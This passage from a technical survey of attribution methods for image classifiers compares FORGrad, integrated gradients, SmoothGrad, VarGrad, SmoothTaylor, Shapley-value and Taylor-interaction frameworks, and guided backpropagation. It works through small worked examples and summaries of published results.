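Some spatial detail in gradients comes from the network's architecture. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced checkerboard patterns in ResNet50's gradients largely to max-pooling, which sends each gradient back to a single position. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. They also attribute the patterns to striding, where a filter skips positions. A strided linear network can have a checkerboard gradient even though its score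 contains no fast variation, so spatial detail can't be a general measure of how fast $S$ varies.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before a method uses it. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and method, to maximise a score based on inserting and deleting pixels, and then test on 1,280 other ImageNet images. The ResNet50 results were:

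| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |

SmoothGrad gains the most, as expected if averaging over noise leaves much of the checkerboard in place. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared hardly change. One likely reason is that squaring turns an alternation between +1 and −1 into a constant, so their maps have less of this pattern to begin with.

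Muzellec and colleagues also used the filtered gradient to predict the score at nearby inputs and found it almost as accurate as the full gradient. They conclude that the discarded detail is noise. That holds for the perturbations they tried, but the two gradients would give different predictions for a perturbation shaped like the discarded detail. Filtering barely changed most scores on another measure, which correlates attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. They attribute this to the measure's bias toward high spatial frequencies.

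The gradient map has no explanation gap, but it has the lowest insertion and deletion score in the table above. The two measures concern changes of different sizes. The gradient is exact for very small changes to the input, while deleting pixels makes large changes.

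## Integrated gradients: averaging along a line and sharing out Taylor terms

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both average the gradient, but over different inputs. Let $\mu$ be any distribution of inputs, and write the mean gradient over it as

$$M_i(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(z)\right]$$

If $\mu$ is a Gaussian centred at $x$, $M_i(\mu)$ is SmoothGrad, and if $\mu$ is concentrated at the point $x$, it is the gradient map. If $\mu$ is uniform on the line segment from the baseline $x'$ to $x$, then $(x_i - x'_i)\,M_i(\mu)$ is integrated gradients. The same product is gradient × input when $\mu$ is concentrated at $x$ and the baseline is zero. These four methods therefore differ in where they average the gradient and in whether they multiply the result by $x_i - x'_i$.

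Below, $S$ can be any single output, but the statements about ReLU networks concern the raw score before softmax.

### Fitting a linear model to gradients

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, derive the same family from a fitting problem. They choose a neighbourhood of the input and a loss function, and look for the linear model that best matches the network there. The weights of that model are the explanation. Eight methods fit the scheme:

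| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient map | The same, as σ goes to 0 | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| Integrated gradients | Input times a number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Input times a number close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Input with some features set to 0 | Squared error |

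Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in score. KernelSHAP uses regression to estimate Shapley values, which are defined below.

Squared error compares the scores of the two models, while the gradient-matching loss compares their slopes. With Gaussian noise and a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient-matching loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla S(x+\varepsilon) - w \big\rVert^2$$

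The mean of a set of vectors minimises the total squared distance to them, so the best $w$ is the SmoothGrad map. This equality holds exactly for any set of noisy copies, unlike the match with C-LIME.

The loss also gives VarGrad a place in the scheme, which Han and colleagues do not mention. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla S(x+\varepsilon) - w \big\rVert^2 = \sum_i (\mathrm{SG}_i - w_i)^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{VarGrad}_i$$

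At the best $w$ the first sum is zero, so the VarGrad values add up to the remaining error. SmoothGrad is the fitted slope for each feature, and VarGrad measures how badly a constant slope fits. In the small network with σ = 1, the remaining error is about 0.40, half of it from each feature.

For integrated gradients, Han and colleagues differentiate the score with respect to a multiplier on each feature. The chain rule then gives an extra factor of $x_i$, which is why the method multiplies by the input.

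They then propose choosing among methods by testing whether the explanation returns $w$ when the network is linear, $S = w \cdot x$. The gradient map, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. Integrated gradients and gradient × input fail because they return $w_i x_i$, although integrated gradients would pass without its final multiplication. The test favours methods that return slopes over those that return contributions to the score, but both describe the linear model correctly.

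Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions for each model they trained on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy (20 features) and one on home-equity credit (24 features). On a network with three hidden layers, the gradient map and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave explanations that resembled those from LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They then disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, since disturbing unimportant features should barely change the prediction. The methods that multiply by the input did best when those features were set to zero, while the gradient map and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added. A benchmark that uses only one type of disturbance can therefore favour some methods over others.

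### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Take any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood. There is always another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d$, where

$$d = \min_{g}\,\max_{z}\;\text{loss of } g \text{ at } z$$

is the worst-case loss of the best linear model $g$ over all inputs $z$.

The earlier saturating function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1-x)$, is a simple example. Its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, which gives a gradient-matching loss of 0 above $x = 1$ but a loss of 1 below it, where the slope is 1. At the same point, integrated gradients uses the average gradient, ½, which gives a loss of ¼ on both sides of $x = 1$. No single slope has a smaller worst-case loss, so $d$ is ¼.

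The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $d$. Any linear model has a loss of at least $d$ on its worst input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input. But that input may look nothing like the original image, so the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that works well in every neighbourhood someone cares about. It does mean that one can't call an explanation best without saying over which inputs.

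### SmoothTaylor, between the line and the cloud

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, wanted to combine the two kinds of average. They draw random points $z$ near the input and use each one as a baseline for a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[(x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(z)\right]$$

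As in integrated gradients, the method multiplies by a displacement from a baseline, but the displacement is now inside the average. If $z = x + \varepsilon$ with Gaussian noise, the displacement is $-\varepsilon_i$. The noise–gradient identity behind SmoothHess then gives

$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\right] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 S_\sigma}{\partial x_i^2}$$

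where $S_\sigma$ is the smoothed score. (Goh and colleagues print the product of gradient and noise without the minus sign, which makes no difference to maps of absolute values.)

With enough samples, SmoothTaylor therefore measures curvature. For a linear score, every attribution tends to zero, no matter how large the weights are. In the small network at $(2, 1)$ with σ = 1, SmoothTaylor gives each feature about 0.19, close to VarGrad's 0.20 and far from the gradient map's $(0, 2)$.

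With few samples, the map also contains sampling error, which may be useful. For a linear score, the estimate for feature $i$ is $-w_i$ times the average noise on that feature. Its typical size is $|w_i|\,\sigma/\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the number of samples. If we take absolute values and average them over windows of pixels, windows with larger weights still score higher.

Goh and colleagues did average absolute values over windows, of 15 × 15 pixels. They explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, replaced the 30 highest-scoring windows one after another with random pixels, and measured the area under the curve of the falling score. They also measured how much each map varies between neighbouring pixels, at several resolutions. Lower is better on both measures:

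| Method | DenseNet121: score, variation | ResNet152: score, variation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 23.63, 1.52 | 22.87, 1.51 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 random-noise baselines | 21.43, 1.39 | 21.02, 1.32 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 200 points | 21.13, 1.16 | 20.86, 1.07 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ chosen per image, 150 points | 19.55, 1.14 | 19.30, 1.05 |

Most of the gain in the score column comes from dropping the black baseline, since integrated gradients with noise baselines scores almost as well as SmoothTaylor with a fixed σ. But SmoothTaylor needs 200 gradients per image, while integrated gradients with 20 baselines and 50 steps each needs 1,000. The last row is weak evidence, because Goh and colleagues chose σ for each image by minimising the same score they report.

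The fixed-σ scores improved slightly as $R$ rose from 100 to 200, so sampling error is probably not the whole reason for the method's success. The results table omits SmoothGrad, so it doesn't show whether multiplying by the noise helps.

### Expanding the line average

Integrated gradients has a Taylor series too. Write $\Delta = x - x'$ for the displacement from baseline to input. A point on the line at a fraction $t$ of the way back from the input is $x - t\Delta$, and the gradient there is

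$$G_i(x - t\Delta) = G_i - t\sum_j H_{ij}\Delta_j + \frac{t^2}{2}\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^3 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\Delta_j\Delta_k - \dots$$

with all derivatives on the right taken at $x$. Averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1 replaces $t$ with ½ and $t^2$ with ⅓, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i\left[G_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j H_{ij}\Delta_j + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^3 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\Delta_j\Delta_k - \dots\right]$$

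*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) gives the Taylor terms up to the Hessian, with the overall sign reversed because the paper measures the displacement from input to baseline.

The Hessian term does not cancel as it does in SmoothGrad, because the line runs from the input only towards the baseline. Integrated gradients therefore depends on second derivatives as well as higher ones.

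Seo and colleagues classify integrated gradients as having no higher-order term, based only on how they wrote each formula. If "higher-order" means that the map depends on higher-order derivatives at the input, integrated gradients belongs in the same category as SmoothGrad.

The series for integrated gradients is also harder to truncate, because the line is long. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a mid-grey colour image of 224 × 224 pixels lies 194 units from black, whereas a noisy copy with σ = 0.15 lies about 58 units from the original. Even small networks can need many terms. Deng and colleagues (2020) compared integrated gradients with its second-order series on networks they trained on MNIST. The average discrepancy was 3.5 per cent for a fully connected network with sigmoid units, but 40 per cent for a convolutional network.

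### How each Taylor term is shared

An expansion around the baseline gives a simpler rule. Start with a single term, $S = x_1 x_2^2$, and a baseline of zero. The derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. At a fraction α of the way from baseline to input both shrink by α², which averages to ⅓ over the line. So

$$\mathrm{IG} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\,x_1x_2^2,\ \tfrac{2}{3}\,x_1x_2^2\right)$$

Gradient × input uses the derivatives at the end of the line and gives $(x_1x_2^2,\ 2x_1x_2^2)$. At $(2, 3)$ the score is 18. Integrated gradients divides it into 6 and 12, while gradient × input gives 18 and 36, which add up to three times the score.

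The input-side series gives the same answer. For $x_1$, the gradient contributes $x_2^2$ inside the bracket and the Hessian term contributes $-x_2^2$, so they cancel and the whole attribution comes from the third derivative.

The same pattern holds for a general term proportional to $x_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots x_d^{\kappa_d}$, with total degree $k = \kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_d$. Integrated gradients gives feature $i$ a fraction $\kappa_i/k$ of the term, and gradient × input gives it $\kappa_i$ times the term. The gradient × input attributions for the term therefore sum to $k$ times its value.

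If every term has the same degree, this overcounting rescales the whole map without changing the ranking. If the degrees differ, the ranking can change. For $S = 3x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(1, 1.5)$, integrated gradients gives $(3, 2.25)$ and ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient × input gives $(3, 4.5)$ and ranks $x_2$ first.

The same overcounting affects SmoothTaylor, which also evaluates the gradient at one end of each displacement. For a quadratic score, its attributions add up to twice the average difference between $S(x)$ and $S(z)$. In the small network, the attributions sum to 0.38 and the average difference is 0.19.

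The rule depends on averaging along a line. Han and colleagues' table multiplies the whole input by one random number, but their appendix writes the multiplier as a vector with one entry per feature. If those entries varied independently, the average would run over a box between baseline and input. For $x_1x_2^2$, the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would then be ⅓ and ½, which do not add up to 1. Integrated gradients requires differentiating with respect to each feature's multiplier separately and then setting all the multipliers equal.

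### ReLU networks without biases

There is a relation between the two methods that needs no Taylor series. Keep the baseline at zero and scale the input by a factor $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(tx) = x_i\int_0^t \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(sx)\,ds$$

and differentiating at $t = 1$ gives $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. Gradient × input is therefore the rate at which the integrated-gradients attribution grows as the input moves away from the baseline.

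A ReLU network without biases satisfies $S(tx) = t\,S(x)$ for every positive $t$, because scaling the input by $t$ scales the value at every unit by $t$ and turns no unit on or off. The gradient is then constant along the line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input wherever the gradient exists at the input. Convolutions and max-pooling preserve this scaling property, but a softmax breaks it. With a nonzero baseline, the two methods generally give different results.

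Biases move the kinks away from the baseline, so the line can cross them. Give the small network's second unit a bias of −½:

$$S(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{relu}\left(x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

At $(2, 1)$ both units are still on. The score is 2.5, and the gradient and gradient × input are both $(0, 2)$. On the line from zero to this point, the second unit's input is $\alpha - ½$, so the unit is off for the first half, where the gradient is $(1, 1)$. The average gradient along the line is $(0.5, 1.5)$, so integrated gradients is $(1, 1.5)$. This adds up to 2.5, as completeness requires, while gradient × input adds up to 2.

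The Hessian at $(2, 1)$ is zero in this network, so the Taylor series around the input predicts $(0, 2)$ for integrated gradients and misses the kink. SmoothGrad and VarGrad have the same problem, because a ReLU network's higher-order derivatives are zero between kinks. Integrated gradients can be described as a function of higher-order derivatives at the input when the score is smooth, but in a ReLU network the extra information comes from the kinks the path crosses.

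A bias on the last layer has no such effect, because it adds the same constant to the score at both ends of the line and leaves every gradient unchanged.

### Independent and interaction effects

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) turns the sharing rule into a general framework. It expands the score around the baseline and sorts the terms by which features appear in them. A term with one feature, such as $x_1^3$, is an independent effect, and a term with several, such as $x_1x_2^2$, is an interaction effect. The paper then describes each attribution method as a rule for dividing these effects among the features.

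Their example is a score for "study room" that depends on whether a book, a desk and a lamp are present, each coded as 0 or 1:

$$S = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

The book has an independent effect of 3, and all three objects share an interaction effect of 2. Occlusion gives the book $3 + 2 = 5$, because removing the book removes both effects. It also gives 2 to the desk and 2 to the lamp, so the interaction is counted three times. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in score when that feature is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the features. For the book, this is $3 + \frac{2}{3}$.

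The main rules, with every method expanded around the baseline, are:

| Method | Independent term | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | All to its feature | In proportion to exponents |
| Shapley value | All to its feature | Equal shares |
| Occlusion | All to its feature | The whole term to every feature in it |
| Gradient × input | Counted once per degree | Counted once per exponent |

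The last row follows from the calculation above, but Deng and colleagues write that gradient × input uses only the first-order term. That is true for an expansion around the input, but they define their effects at the baseline. For $x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, every first-order term is zero, yet gradient × input gives nonzero attributions.

The total interaction effect of a set of features doesn't require derivatives. Deng and colleagues prove that it equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that one can compute by switching features on and off. For two features it is

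$$S(x_1, x_2) - S(x_1, x'_2) - S(x'_1, x_2) + S(x'_1, x'_2)$$

In the original small network, with input $(2, 1)$ and baseline zero, the interaction is $2 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 1$. The independent effects are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally and gives $(0.5, 1.5)$, while occlusion gives $(1, 2)$. Integrated gradients gives $(0, 2)$, which assigns the whole interaction to $x_2$. The exponents of Taylor terms can't explain this split, because both kinks pass through the baseline and the score has no Taylor series there. Deng and colleagues suggest studying a softplus network instead, but its derivatives where the kinks were depend on β.

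The framework also leaves out the noise-based methods. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) separates methods that measure sensitivity to small changes from methods that divide up the difference in score between input and baseline. The gradient map, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are in the first group, and the framework mainly covers the second. So it relates integrated gradients to Shapley values and occlusion, but not to VarGrad.

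### Criteria for a fair division

In 2023, Deng and colleagues judged each rule by three principles. The attributions should cover almost all the Taylor terms, give no part of a term to a feature that does not appear in it, and divide each term completely without counting any of it twice. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and most versions of DeepLIFT satisfy all three. Occlusion fails the third because it counts interactions repeatedly.

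By their assessment, gradient × input divides terms completely but covers too few of them. On a common expansion around the baseline, it instead covers every term but counts each degree-$k$ term $k$ times, so it fails on complete division.

The 2020 version replaced one of the principles with a requirement that the baseline be unbiased, with similar displacements for all features. Integrated gradients failed this requirement because a black baseline gives bright pixels large displacements. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, satisfied every principle. But a common choice of baselines, according to the 2020 version, is a Gaussian centred on the input. For a linear score, the attribution is then $w_i$ times an average displacement of zero, so this unbiased choice gives every feature zero attribution and removes the effect one wants to explain.

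The later paper's own theorem shows that integrated gradients divides an interaction term according to its exponents. At $(10, 1)$, the term $x_1x_2^2$ equals 10, and $x_1$ gets a third of it although it is ten times larger than $x_2$. This contradicts the paper's reason for recommending the Shapley value for images, which is that integrated gradients gives brighter pixels a larger share of an interaction. A black pixel gets nothing from either method because it equals the baseline.

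The experiments offer modest support for the framework. In the 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues tested how well explanations predict the change in score when square patches are removed from MNIST digits. For a convolutional network with sigmoid units, the average error was 0.48 for first-order Taylor explanations and 0.27 for second-order ones. With softplus units, the errors were 0.84 and 0.75. These results are relevant to Seo and colleagues' conjecture that higher-order derivatives improve explanations. But removing a patch is a large change, and an extra Taylor term should help predict large changes, so the results don't show that a map with higher-order terms ranks the pixels better.

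### Axioms that single out integrated gradients

Since integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the three principles of 2023, choosing between them takes a further requirement. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have shown that certain sets of axioms leave integrated gradients as the only possible method. A short argument for polynomials, with a baseline of zero, gives the idea. Ask for three properties:

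- The attributions for a sum of two scores are the sums of their attributions (linearity).
- Changing the units of a feature does not change its attribution.
- If the score depends only on the sum of the features, each feature gets a share in proportion to its value.

For $S = (c_1x_1 + c_2x_2)^3$, where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ act as changes of unit, the last two properties give the first feature an attribution of $c_1x_1(c_1x_1 + c_2x_2)^2$. The coefficient of $c_1c_2^2$ is $3x_1x_2^2$ in the score and $x_1x_2^2$ in the attribution. By linearity, the first feature must get one third of $x_1x_2^2$, which is its integrated-gradients share. The same comparison determines the shares for all other exponents.

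The Shapley value violates the proportional rule. For $S = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 2)$, integrated gradients divides the score of 27 into 9 and 18, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 10 and 17. Whether this is a drawback depends on the features. Proportional shares make sense for two amounts of the same substance, but less clearly for different kinds of things, such as a lamp and a desk.

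### When completeness does not help

Axioms of this kind do not guarantee that an attribution answers a practical question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any moderately rich class of models, a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Neural networks easily meet the richness condition, and the methods covered include integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. The result applies to describing the model's local behaviour, identifying spurious features, and algorithmic recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would alter the decision.

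Two scores with one input illustrate the problem:

$$S(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x), \qquad T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{relu}\left(x - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Both are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with a baseline of zero, any complete method must attribute 1 to the input for both. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $S$ is 1 and the slope of $T$ is −1. Suppose someone who knows only the attribution has to guess whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the score. If they answer "yes" with probability $p$, they are right with probability $p$ for $S$ and $1 - p$ for $T$. When the two scores are equally likely, they are right half the time, whatever $p$ is.

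The difficulty remains with more features. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are linear, so adding the same function of the other features to both scores changes both attribution maps by the same amounts, and the maps remain identical.

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it in the same way. Here its values, 1 and −1, lead to the correct answer, but it can fail for larger changes. The score $\mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1.1)$ has the same value and slope as $S$ at $x = 1$, yet raising $x$ to 1.3 increases $S$ to 1.3 and lowers the other score to 0.9. The gradient determines whether a sufficiently small change in $x$ raises or lowers the score, but not how small the change must be.

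The condition on the class of models also matters. For ReLU networks without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input, so dividing each nonzero feature's attribution by $x_i$ recovers the slope. The counterexample depends on the bias of −⅔ in $T$.

A fair defence of integrated gradients is that completeness is meant to account for the difference in score between input and baseline, not to reveal slopes. In the example, the input does account for the whole difference. But this defence does not justify reading the map as a list of pixels whose change would alter the prediction.

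One could also reply that Bilodeau and colleagues prove only that such methods can fail, and that training might rarely produce scores like $T$. Checking how often the sign of a feature's attribution matches the sign of the effect of slightly increasing that feature would test this. The erratic gradients that Smilkov and colleagues saw give some reason to doubt that such scores are rare. If the slope changes sign between images that look the same, the total change along a line from a black image is weak evidence about the slope at the end.

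Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task concretely. Evaluating the model many times can then work better than using a complex attribution method. For instance, one can test whether brightening a patch raises the score by brightening it and running the model again. Testing every pixel separately takes many model runs, but SmoothGrad predicts the average effect of changes at the chosen noise scale. One can also estimate SmoothGrad from scores alone.

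## Changing the backward pass: guided backpropagation and its relatives

In this section, $S$ is a raw class score, before softmax. The gradient map, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and integrated gradients depend only on the function $S$, so two networks that return the same score for every input get the same maps, even if their layers differ. Guided backpropagation and its relatives replace the derivative at some layers during the backward pass, so their maps also depend on how the network computes $S$.

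### Three rules at a ReLU

As before, $z$ is the value that a ReLU received on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above. With $\mathbf 1[z>0]$ for a switch that equals 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the three rules are:

$$\underbrace{\mathbf 1[z>0]\,R}_{\text{gradient}} \qquad\quad \underbrace{\max(0,R)}_{\text{DeconvNet}} \qquad\quad \underbrace{\mathbf 1[z>0]\,\max(0,R)}_{\text{guided backpropagation}}$$

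The rules agree at the other layers, as Simonyan and colleagues showed for DeconvNet. DeconvNet uses flipped filters, just as the gradient of a convolution does. For max-pooling, it records the positions of the maxima, called "switches", and passes the signal back to them, which is also where the gradient goes.

Springenberg and colleagues used guided backpropagation to see which part of an image activates a unit deep in the network. Most of the work below applies it to class scores.

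### The gradient of a different network

With one hidden layer, we can work out exactly what guided backpropagation computes. Take $S = \sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{relu}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$. The signal that reaches unit $k$ is its output weight $a_k$, and the rule discards it if it is negative. The map is therefore the exact gradient of

$$S^+(x) = \sum_{k:\,a_k>0} a_k\,\mathrm{relu}(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$$

which is the network without its negatively weighted units. For the small network, $S^+ = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$, whose gradient at $(2, 1)$ is $(1, 1)$.

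Now add a second class that uses the same two hidden units:

$$T(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$$

At $(2, 1)$ the gradient of $S$ is $(0, 2)$ and the gradient of $T$ is $(1,1) - 3(1,-1) = (-2, 4)$. A small increase in $x_1$ does not change the first class's score and lowers the second's. But both guided maps are $(1, 1)$, and they would still be $(1, 1)$ if the weight were −300 instead of −3.

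Guided maps can still differ between classes when the positive weights differ. The score $-S$, for example, has the guided map $(1, -1)$. So the loss of negative evidence does not explain by itself why guided maps of real photographs hardly change with the class. (With several hidden layers there is also no single reduced network, because the sign of the signal at a lower unit can change when a unit above it switches.)

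The same small network shows that guided backpropagation is neither a smoothed gradient nor a series of higher-order derivatives. Since $\mathrm{relu}(u) = u + \mathrm{relu}(-u)$, we can rewrite its score as

$$S(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) + (x_2-x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)$$

A network with a direct connection from input to output can compute this. It returns the same score as the original everywhere, so it has the same gradient, SmoothGrad map and VarGrad map. At $(2, 1)$ the last unit is off, and the direct connection has no ReLU where guided backpropagation could discard anything. The guided map of the rewritten network is therefore $(1,1) + (-1,1) = (0,2)$, while the original network's is $(1,1)$. No formula that uses only $S$ and its derivatives can return both. Guided backpropagation thus lacks the property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

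### What averaging over noise can't restore

One can average guided maps over noisy copies of the input, just as SmoothGrad averages gradients. With σ = 1, the two classes give:

| Map at (2, 1) | $S$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| SmoothGrad | (0.22, 1.74) | (−1.30, 3.26) |
| VarGrad | (0.20, 0.20) | (1.66, 1.66) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Guided, mean over noise | (0.98, 0.98) | (0.98, 0.98) |
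| Guided, variance over noise | (0.02, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.02) |

The averaged guided map is the SmoothGrad map of $S^+$. Noise changes which units are on but not the output weights, so the negatively weighted units lose their signal in every noisy copy. They do so in a network of any depth, provided that the last hidden layer consists of ReLUs and feeds the score directly. In lower layers, a unit's signal can be negative for one noisy copy and positive for another. The rule discards the negative signals before averaging, so they cannot cancel the positive ones.

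### Why guided maps look like the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, try to explain why guided backpropagation and DeconvNet give cleaner pictures than the gradient but hardly respond to the choice of class. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Its weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Their Theorem 1 states that with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map of this network is approximately the input image, whichever class is explained.

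To see why, take one patch $y$ of the image. A filter $w$ responds to it when $w \cdot y > 0$. Among random filters that respond, the components perpendicular to $y$ point every way and cancel, while the component along $y$ is always positive. On average, then, the responding filters look like the patch:

$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

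The backward pass adds up the filters that responded to an image patch, each multiplied by the signal from the layer above. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch. The overlapping copies, each in its original position, form the image.

In the plain gradient, positive and negative signals are equally common, so the copies cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet keeps only positive signals, but it also includes filters that did not respond. The average of all the random filters is zero, so DeconvNet produces noise too.

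The copy of a patch grows in proportion to $N$, and the noise around it grows like $\sqrt{Np}$, where $p$ is the number of values in a patch. Working out the constants, the ratio of copy to noise is about

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{N}{p}}$$

Local connections matter here because they keep $p$ small. Nie and colleagues tested a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, so $p = 147$ and the ratio is 0.42 for a single patch. Averaging over overlapping patches reduces the noise further. They also tested a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each of which takes in the whole image, so the ratio is only 0.05. A photograph of a cat was recognisable in the convolutional network's guided map. The fully connected network's guided map was noise, as were the gradient and DeconvNet maps for both networks.

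### The proof of Theorem 1

In their acknowledgements, Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of Theorem 1, but they do not describe the error. In the printed proof, they derive a sum of patches, each divided by its own length $\lVert y\rVert$. They then recover the image from this sum by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the image's borders.

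Photographs don't satisfy the first assumption. Without it, the theorem still implies that the guided map of a random network is a recognisable picture, but faint patches count as much as bright ones. The map is therefore closer to the photograph with its local contrast evened out than to the photograph itself.

The printed proof also contains an error about the filters that do not respond. Their contributions should be zero, but the proof treats them as distributed over the plane perpendicular to the patch. Both versions have a mean of zero, so Theorem 1 still holds. In the companion theorem about the plain gradient, the error makes the covariance of the noise depend slightly on the image. Correcting it removes that dependence, which makes the contrast with guided backpropagation slightly stronger than Nie and colleagues claim.

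### How DeconvNet recovers an image

On trained networks DeconvNet does produce recognisable pictures, which Nie and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. The maximum in a pooling window is usually the output of an active unit, so sending the signal back only to that position has much the same effect as the switch $\mathbf 1[z>0]$, which DeconvNet otherwise lacks. The two differ when a window contains several active units or none, and this may account for the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, its DeconvNet map became recognisable.

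This fits an earlier result from Springenberg and colleagues, who replaced the strides in their trained network with max-pooling to compare the methods with and without switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, while DeconvNet failed completely without switches. With no pooling and no forward switch, nothing about the particular image enters DeconvNet's backward pass.

### From random networks to trained ones

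Adding layers to a random network changes little, because the signals that reach the first layer are still roughly Gaussian with mean zero. Training has a larger effect because trained first-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery.

Their argument that this filtering doesn't depend on the class is weaker. In a trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, they compared the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer and found nearly identical histograms. They infer that the modified gradients of any two such units are nearly the same image, in which case any positive mixture of them is also that image. But two units can have the same histogram with their weights in entirely different places, and ordinary backpropagation would then give them different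 gradients. The inference requires something like the random-network argument, in which it doesn't matter which weights are positive.

The experiments are more convincing than this step. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those two classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the random and the trained VGG-16. Giving the dense layers random weights also left the guided backpropagation maps almost unchanged. The next section covers this kind of test.

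They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two hardly changed. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of the class, because the gradient map may change considerably under any small perturbation, including one that leaves the predicted class unchanged, as Smilkov and colleagues saw. A random perturbation of the same size would have been a useful control.

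*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets maps from modified backward passes more favourably, arguing that they represent the input information the network used in its decision rather than scores for the individual inputs. That would explain why they resemble parts of the photograph. But it can be only partly right for guided backpropagation, because $T$ in the small network uses the difference $x_1 - x_2$ with a weight of −3, and none of that information appears in the guided map.

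### Products of non-negative matrices

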